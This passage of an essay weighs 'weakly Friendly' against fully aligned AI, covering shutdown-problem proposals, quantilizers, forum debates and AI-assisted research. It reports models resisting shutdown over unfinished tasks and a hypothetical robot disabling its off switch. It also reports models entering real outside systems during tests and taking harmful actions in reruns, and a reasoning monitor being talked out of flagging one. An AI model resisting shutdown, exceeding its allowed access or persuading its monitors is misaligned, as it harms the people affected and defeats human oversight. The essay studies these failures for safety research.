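The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty extends far beyond AIs that are certain of their goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the proof's six assumptions. Among them are that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end, and that it cares only about the results of pressing the button, not the button itself. Such an agent acts on its preferences between those results, and since most agents expect to achieve more by staying on, many will try to prevent shutdown. In 2026 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that unfinished tasks had led some leading language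 models to resist shutdown, so the problem isn't confined to idealised agents.

Thornley's solution, developed in a 2025 paper, is to train agents that have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time before someone shuts them down. For example, such an agent prefers achieving more by noon to achieving less by noon, but has no preference between running until noon and running until evening.

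Suppose a robot collects coins. If its owner shuts it down at noon, it will have 5 coins, and if it runs until evening, it will have 12. It can disable its off switch, which raises its chance of running until evening from 50% to 99% but takes time in which it could have collected one coin. An ordinary maximiser compares the averages:

- leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5 coins;
- disable the switch: 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 11 = 10.93 coins.

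It disables the switch. Thornley's agent makes a separate comparison for each length of time it might run. If it runs until noon, disabling the switch leaves it with 4 coins instead of 5. If it runs until evening, it gets 11 instead of 12. Disabling the switch is worse either way, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

This approach avoids the deference objection because the agent's attitude to shutdown doesn't depend on what it has yet to learn. An agent that is completely certain that only coins matter can still not interfere with its shutdown switch. The approach also doesn't require the designers to get the rest of the agent's goals right.

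The proposal is weak because it depends on the agent losing a coin when it disables the switch. If the agent lost nothing, it would have no reason to leave the switch alone. If it could collect coins faster by copying itself to a thousand other computers, it would do so whether it expected to run until noon or evening, and its owner would then find it much harder to shut down. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always requires giving something up, which is plausible when the resistance is deliberate but less so when it is a side effect, as with the copies.

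Thornley and four colleagues have started to train such agents. Their method reduces an agent's reward each time it repeats a length, so the agent learns to vary the length while doing as well as it can at each one. The method worked in small grid worlds, but this falls far short of showing that a superintelligence would learn the same behavior.

In another 2025 paper, Nayebi proposed a design in which deference is a goal in its own right. The AI has five separate scores. In order of priority, they are for:

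1. deferring to people;
2. keeping the off switch available to them;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact, measured by a version of AUP;
5. doing its task.

The AI weights each score heavily enough to outweigh all the lower-ranked scores combined, then adds them up. If refusing a shutdown order loses 1,000 points and the lower-ranked scores can add at most 500 in total, refusing lowers the AI's overall score, however certain it is about its task.

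Nayebi proved that this AI accepts shutdown in a version of the off-switch game in which neither the human nor the AI sees everything. The result also holds over many steps and for AIs that create other AIs. If the AI learns its five scores slightly wrong or plans slightly badly, its chance of breaking a safety rule stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

The design shifts the difficulty to defining the scores. Someone has to define "deferring to people" well enough that the AI can't satisfy the definition by, for example, persuading them never to give an order it would dislike. That is a much smaller task than defining everything people value, but the AI will search for gaps in this definition as hard as in any other. Nayebi also considered an attacker who can rewrite the AI. No general method can determine whether the altered AI will ever resist correction, because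 such a method could be used to solve the halting problem. Engineers can still check the AI's behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

### The frameworks on the three scales

The table places each framework on the three scales of Friendliness.

| Framework | Good | Certainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle or tool | Whatever people can achieve with its advice | No general bound | Questions whose answers people can judge |
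| AUP | Tasks that need little change to the world | No bound in the original; Overman and Bayati limit the average rate of failure | Harm that affects the auxiliary goals; with Overman and Bayati's rule, failures people can notice and survive |
| Quantilizer | Somewhat more than the trusted distribution | Risk at most 1/q times the base risk | One decision, in conditions where the base risk is known |
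| Off-switch game | Up to the AI's full ability | A proof that the AI gains by deferring | An uncertain AI and a reliable human |
| Thornley's agents | Nearly the AI's full ability | A proof that the AI won't pay to resist shutdown | Any goal, where resistance has a cost |
| Nayebi's design | Limited by the impact score | A bound that depends on the errors in the scores | Many steps and successors, if the errors stay small |

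Quantilizers come closest to the formal definition of weak Friendliness, because they supply a number for δ, the probability of catastrophe. This number doesn't rise if the AI becomes better at ranking plans, but it does if the plans themselves become more dangerous, because that raises the base risk. This would happen, for example, if a ministry's staff gained the power to release gene drives.

The corrigible designs allow the AI to do the most good, but corrigibility alone doesn't limit the harm the AI does before someone tries to shut it down. Nayebi adds an impact score for this reason. Thornley's agents could also choose their plans by quantilizing, which would limit the risk from each plan and still let people stop the next one.

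Self-modification is a problem for most of the frameworks. People might ask an oracle for the code of a better AI, and Yudkowsky pointed out that to describe an AI that always does the right thing, the oracle would already have to contain a full solution to Friendliness. An AI under AUP might build an unrestrained helper. A quantilizer could also hand its work to a maximiser, but the bound applies to that action too. If officials would do it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in 10,000.

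## Whether to pursue weak Friendliness first

Nobody knows how to build a strongly Friendly AI, so people could build a weakly Friendly one first and work on the strong kind later. In the early 2010s a writer on LessWrong argued for something like this by asking which of two instructions would be easier to formalise, that is, to state precisely enough for a machine:

- prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and don't get out of your box while doing it;
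- do whatever humanity's coherent extrapolated volition wants.

The "box" is the computer the AI's makers have confined it to. The writer agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI must keep its goals through many rounds of self-improvement, but couldn't see why every AI needed all human values. For example, an AI that designs a faster aeroplane presumably doesn't need to know that people hate being bored.

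One reader thought the two instructions were about equally hard. Another objected that the Riemann hypothesis is a special case because it is pure mathematics, and that a real-world task would be more likely to need Yudkowsky's full theory. A third suspected that the hypothesis might be impossible to prove or disprove, and suggested giving the AI a deadline. This is a sensible precaution, because an AI working on a problem it can never solve could always use more computers.

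### The proof and the box

AI has now carried out the mathematical half of the modest instruction. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof in November 2026, chose the approach, and Claude overtook him near the end. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler branch of mathematics. The method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

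According to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics, and separate programs then checked the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

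Claude did something mathematicians had wanted for more than 160 years, and nobody had to tell it what people value. CEV was still as undefined as it had been in 2004, so the LessWrong writer was right about the first half of the instruction. The result also counts a little against the idea that any AI this capable must be dangerous. Months earlier, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* had quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT as saying that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". People have now dealt with such an AI without disaster, though only for a few weeks.

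But nobody formalised "stay in your box", and other Claude models had already left their boxes. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them, and their instructions didn't specify which systems they were allowed to touch. They tended to ignore or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. One stopped as soon as it realised it was in a real system. In reruns of the most serious incident, another model stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

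Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task, so these AIs were not plotting to escape. A model can leave its box unintentionally if it is mistaken about where the box ends, and a strong drive to finish its task gives it a reason to make that mistake. A formal version of "stay in your box" would therefore have to cover how the AI forms beliefs about its surroundings, as well as what it does.

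A simpler solution for mathematics is to disconnect the AI from the network. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test computers had been isolated as intended. An AI that only writes proofs loses little without network access. The malaria AI would lose much more, because it has to order bed nets and talk to clinics, and disconnecting it would block the actions it should take along with those it shouldn't.

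The incidents also illustrate how easily people can misjudge the probability of a failure, since a small δ measured in one set of environments can be worthless in another. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no further cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but in most of those transcripts the models probably had no open connection to misuse. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the worst incident in a simulation, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

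### A smaller target

The simplest argument for weak Friendliness is that it requires less. One forum writer compared it to a speed limit, since people were allowed to drive before anyone had invented a car that is safe at any speed. The same writer thought an AI with only some human values might be safer than one with all of them, because human values include paranoia, boundless ambition and loyalty to one's own tribe. Defenders of CEV would answer that people who thought longer would discard these. They may be right, but the strong plan would then also depend on that prediction.

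Aiming for the strong standard and narrowly missing could also be worse than not trying. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft from the forum, describes an AI that truly loves humanity and concludes, through reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that it should euthanize everyone. An AI that had only learned to schedule bed net distribution would be unlikely to consider the question.

The main objection is that avoiding bad side effects may require the whole of human values. In the thread where The Dao of Bayes described a weakly Friendly AI as a kind of system operator, one reader worried that an AI told to end war and famine might suddenly decide it needed more resources or had to spy on everybody. This reader thought that preventing all such side effects looked very close to strong Friendliness.

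Another participant tried to get round the problem with careful wording. The AI would only list plans, each of which would raise living standards in Nigeria within twenty years until the country got the same rating as Finland on a United Nations scale. A think tank would study the list, and people would carry out only a plan that it approved. A critic soon found several ways for this to go wrong:

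- the AI doesn't mention side effects that nobody asked about, and the chosen plan does something horrible to Finland or to Nigeria's neighbours;
- the AI finds its plans by simulating Nigeria millions of times, with simulated people realistic enough to pass for human, and most of the simulations end badly for them;
- the plan lets a small group take over Nigeria, or the world;
- the AI needs more computing power, and nobody has specified how it may get it.

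The wording has another hole that the critic didn't spell out. Nigeria could match Finland's rating if Finland became poor.

These failures need different repairs. A fixed budget would limit the AI's use of computing power. To protect Finland, the think tank could demand a forecast of deaths and incomes in every country, which is tedious but involves no deep philosophy. The takeover is harder to prevent, because someone has to decide how much power is too much, although people agree about extreme cases. Preventing cruelty in the simulations requires a view on whether simulated people can suffer. Wei Dai thought an AI would need a complete moral philosophy to answer that question, among others, but a cautious designer could forbid simulations detailed enough to raise it. None of the repairs requires the AI to know what makes music good or why people get bored.

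So a weakly Friendly AI probably needs much more of human ethics than the phrase "avoid catastrophe" suggests, but not all of it. The repairs give no assurance that the list of holes is complete. The critic pointed out that an AI much cleverer than people could ruin things in ways they understand no better than a dog understands human affairs. The think tank would be no help with those. This is a strong reason to keep C, the limit on the AI's capability, well below that level, and a weaker reason to give up on weak Friendliness.

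The critic also thought that writing reasonable-sounding English clauses had nothing to do with making an AI friendly. That was fair when a programmer had to turn each clause into code. It is much less fair now that language models can follow English instructions and companies publish long English descriptions of how their models should behave. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at its task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

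Both documents are much closer to the weak standard than to the strong one, since neither tells a model to work out the best feasible future and bring it about, though neither specifies δ. In practice, these two developers have already chosen to start with something like weak Friendliness. But a published standard is only evidence of what a company wants, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Anthropic's incidents suggest that "Fail rather than work around the rules" is much harder to instil than to write.

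### Whether a nanny would already be Friendly

Aiming for weak Friendliness first saves no work if a weakly Friendly AI is as hard to build as a strongly Friendly one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a "Nanny AI" that would watch over humanity and prevent disasters until people understood superintelligence better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote that it might be "FAI-complete", meaning that its builders might have to solve every problem involved in building a full Friendly AI.

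In a 2012 exchange, Hallquist pointed out that two claims were getting mixed up here:

1. Whoever can build a Nanny AI can build a Friendly AI.
2. Whoever has built a Nanny AI has built a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser had replied to Goertzel that Nanny AI may be FAI-complete and is "thus" really full-blown Friendly AI, even if Goertzel's description doesn't make it sound that way. Hallquist observed that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A satellite launcher is not a missile, for example, even though an engineer who can put a satellite into orbit can also build a missile that reaches another continent, because the hard parts are the same.

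Claim 2 is false under the formal definition of strong Friendliness given earlier, because a nanny that only prevented disasters would fall far short of the best feasible outcome. Claim 1 might be true. If it is, the argument from a smaller target fails for any AI powerful enough to guard the whole world, but not for the malaria AI, which doesn't need that much power.

Even if claim 1 is true, there could be reasons to build the nanny first. People who could build either AI might prefer the nanny if they could still correct its mistakes. But as another participant in the exchange noted, an AI that maximises some quantity will normally try to suppress rivals that maximise something else, so the nanny's designers would have to explicitly require it to let people replace it. Without that requirement, weak Friendliness would be permanent rather than a step towards strong Friendliness.

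### Buying time

Yudkowsky saw some value in an imperfect AI that gave people more time. In his story about a failed utopia, an AI gives people new, supposedly better partners and ignores their existing relationships. When readers asked whether he would choose that world over the real one, he said he probably would, because people are dying now and the story's world would leave more time to work on "FAI 2.0". He added that the scenario wasn't meant to be likely, and that most programmers stupid enough to build such an AI would just kill you.

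Unlike that AI, which gained time by controlling the world, an AI that merely does no harm gains none. If one laboratory builds an AI that doesn't want to leave its box, somebody else may still build one that does, and several people in the discussion of the Riemann question considered this decisive. One of them saw only two ways out. Either governments stop everyone from building an unsafe AI, or somebody builds a powerful Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one. This commenter preferred the second because it only requires being very good at technology, not enforcing an unenforceable law on the whole world.

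The problem with pursuing weak Friendliness first is that an AI needs power to stop reckless projects in other countries, and the more power it has, the less its own limits protect people from it. An AI that schedules the distribution of bed nets can be safe because it can do so little, but for the same reason it can't stop a laboratory on another continent. An AI that could would be a Nanny AI, with all the problems described in the last section. There may be something in between, such as an AI that helps inspectors check what other companies' computers are doing while people make the decisions, though this works only if there is an agreement to allow inspections.

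The commenter may also have dismissed the law too quickly. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had called it a fundamental error to ignore the political process. The Singularity Institute had predicted in its guidelines that any regulations Congress produced would be "completely unworkable", and concluded that regulation was unnecessary anyway.

In 2026 many people inside the industry moved towards Hibbard's view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, had asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broad slowdown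 in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted a slower pace but argued that companies would manage it themselves. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

This is evidence that the people closest to the work think time is short and more of it would be valuable, but not that they will get more. It also suggests that any extra time would come from an agreement between people, who would use a weakly Friendly AI during the pause rather than to create it.

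### Getting AI to help

The most ambitious argument for weak first is that a weakly Friendly AI could help people solve the strong problem. In the discussion below Dai's 2013 essay on approaches to Friendliness, one reader put numbers on this. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs, not much cleverer than people but running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. (At that speed, 50 years of work takes about 15 days.)

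Dai thought such AIs would probably speed up capability more than safety, because building a more capable AI is a technical problem, while much of Friendliness is philosophy. The reader answered that technical skill could still help a lot. The AIs could write software to detect unwanted behaviour in other AIs, or design ones that are easier to "domesticate", for example because they care only about the near future and are easily satisfied. People could also give them small jobs with built-in checks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma, or predicting how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers, after which the researcher would read one at random and rate it.

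Dai then asked how this could be so fast if people still did a substantial part of the work. The objection is serious. Suppose people have to check and direct the project at ordinary human speed, and that this takes only 1% of the original 50 years. That is six months, more than ten times as long as the AIs need for everything else. To finish in a month, people would have to do less than 0.1% of the work, and they would have almost no time to learn whether their methods of control worked. The reader conceded the risk, but pointed out that in past arms races the leader has often been more than a month ahead, so the project might not need to finish so fast.

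This argument now concerns the near future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published studies in one benchmark in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with that of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was as good as or better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time the following April.

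Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't reach the highest level, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured. The estimate is rough because it comes from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to rate the work of AI has its own risks.

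AI can now do real research without being superintelligent, which seemed the most speculative part of the argument in 2013. Dai's worry is harder to settle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing data may not capture whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep up. The few available figures are mixed. In a sample week in July, Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing on safety, but 12% of the AI-driven portion, so AI-driven work leaned more towards safety than the rest. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that these figures are conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability. Even so, most of the AI-driven computing went to work other than safety.

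Human review is also a bottleneck. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. One automatic monitor checked every action before it happened, and another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People looked at about 50 of the most urgent cases a week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Nobody could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so machines already did most of the supervision.

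### Trusting the helper

An AI's help with safety is worth having only if people can trust it. An AI of low intelligence may be safe to consult but unable to solve the safety problem, while a highly intelligent one may be able to solve it but be unsafe to consult until somebody already has. Good intentions aren't enough either, since doctors once bled their patients to cure them. One forum writer imagined asking an honest AI, about as intelligent as the smartest people, how to make it friendlier. The AI replies that it doesn't really know what the writer means by that, because the writer doesn't really know either.

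But people don't have to trust a source if they can check what it tells them, as with the Riemann proof. An AI could also supply proofs for some open problems in Friendliness, such as whether an agent with certain properties will keep its goal when it builds a successor.

Someone must state what would be good for humanity before there is anything to prove, and proof checking does not help with that step. An AI could propose a statement, but people would then be judging a philosophical claim from a source that argues better than they do.

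Anthropic's assessment includes a small example of how this can go wrong. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents, and found that they would have missed the worst one because the model argued that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. This could happen without either being hostile. A monitor that blocks certain actions whatever the reason is harder to persuade than one that judges arguments. Anthropic's newer live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

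A weakly Friendly AI could help a great deal with work that people can check, such as mathematics, software and finding flaws in other systems. It could help much less with deciding what people should value. Strong Friendliness depends more on that decision, and weak Friendliness more on checkable work, so AI help may do more to improve weak Friendliness than to turn it into strong Friendliness.

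### Partial alignment and the point of no return

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of getting by with partial success. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no, because an AI's values needn't be perfect for the future to go very well, and designers who really understood what they were doing could build in some tolerance for error. But they think "partial alignment" would still probably be catastrophic.

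They are replying to people who expect AI to improve in small steps, with a chance to fix mistakes at each one. They argue that AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first AIs powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. Even in a mature science, it would be hard to deal with all those differences in advance, and they compare AI today to alchemy. Their argument doesn't rely on a sudden jump in ability, since AIs not far beyond the human level cause the disaster in their book. They also don't think that mostly right values give mostly good results. An AI could act nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good outcome.

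The last point is correct but doesn't count against weak Friendliness, which requires the chance of catastrophe to be tiny within a stated range, not just good behaviour on average. People can sometimes meet this requirement by keeping the range small.

The point-of-no-return argument is much more damaging, because it concerns leaving the range. Anthropic's incidents give it some support. The company's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and then a configuration mistake created one. If testers can overlook a situation like that, they can certainly overlook situations that arise only for a superintelligence.

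The first of two good replies is that people may not have to cross the gap Yudkowsky and Soares describe, between very weak AIs and very powerful ones, in a single step. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same faults in earlier models and found that more alignment training reduced one of them, as believers in small steps would predict. Yet in one simulated test the rate fell from 80% to 30%, which is still far above one in a million, and the company found no single root cause. According to The Decoder, *When AI builds itself* lists whether people could solve alignment once AI fully improves itself among the things Anthropic is "least certain about", and warns that rare failures might compound.

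Carlsmith gives the other reply, that safety doesn't have to come from an AI's values alone. The incidents fit this fairly well. Several safeguards that Anthropic normally uses were absent, and it found that some of them would have blocked most or all of the three main incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would get through all of these safeguards, and they may well be right about a sufficiently powerful AI. In that case, weak Friendliness is worth pursuing only if people stop before they build such an AI or solve strong Friendliness by then.

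### A rough calculation

A small model makes it easier to see what the choice depends on. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a direct attempt at strong Friendliness succeeds with probability 0.1, after allowing for the danger that someone else causes a disaster first. Going for weak Friendliness first takes three successes:

- the weakly Friendly AI works, with probability 0.5;
- nobody else causes a disaster in the meantime, with probability 0.8;
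- strong Friendliness follows, with probability 0.5.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so starting with weak Friendliness is twice as likely to end in strong Friendliness as the other plan. For each probability, the next table gives the value at which the two plans become equally good if the others stay fixed.

| Condition | Probability in the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
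| The weakly Friendly AI works | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nobody else causes a disaster | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strong Friendliness follows | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If weak Friendliness works less than a quarter of the time, people should try for the strong kind directly. Someone who agrees with the critic of the Nigeria plan that a harmless AI is nearly as hard to specify as a perfect one might well choose a number that low. But that person should probably also lower the 0.1, which is already higher than Karnofsky allowed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* for a finished and carefully checked design.

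The 0.8 depends on the length of the wait. If other developers have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, 0.8 corresponds to about two years of waiting, and weak first loses its advantage after a little under nine years. If an agreement between governments cut the risk to 2% a year, the advantage would last for about 45 years. A slowdown would therefore help this plan more than almost any improvement in the AI itself.

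The model treats the three conditions as independent, but they aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, weak Friendliness works with probability 0.9 and leads to strong Friendliness with probability 0.9. If it is hard, both probabilities are 0.1. Each step still has an average probability of 0.5, but the chance that both succeed is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and multiplying by 0.8 for the third condition gives about 0.33 instead of 0.2. The correlation helps the plan that needs several successes because the successes tend to occur together.

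Another assumption of the model is that every failure of the weakly Friendly AI is final. Suppose instead that people notice half of these failures in time and get one more try, with the same chance of success. The probability that weak Friendliness works rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the total from 0.2 to 0.25. Anthropic's incidents were recoverable failures, though one went unnoticed from January until August. People get no second try once an AI has passed the point of no return.

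Finally, the model assigns no value to weak Friendliness that never leads to strong Friendliness. In the example, there is also a 0.2 chance (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) that the weakly Friendly AI works and nobody causes a disaster during the wait, but strong Friendliness still doesn't follow. People would be alive, and fewer would have malaria. If that is worth half as much as complete success, the plan's expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and it beats the direct attempt whenever weak Friendliness works more than about one time in six. Someone who cares mainly about Dai's astronomical waste would value this outcome at close to nothing, unless it left open the chance of doing better.
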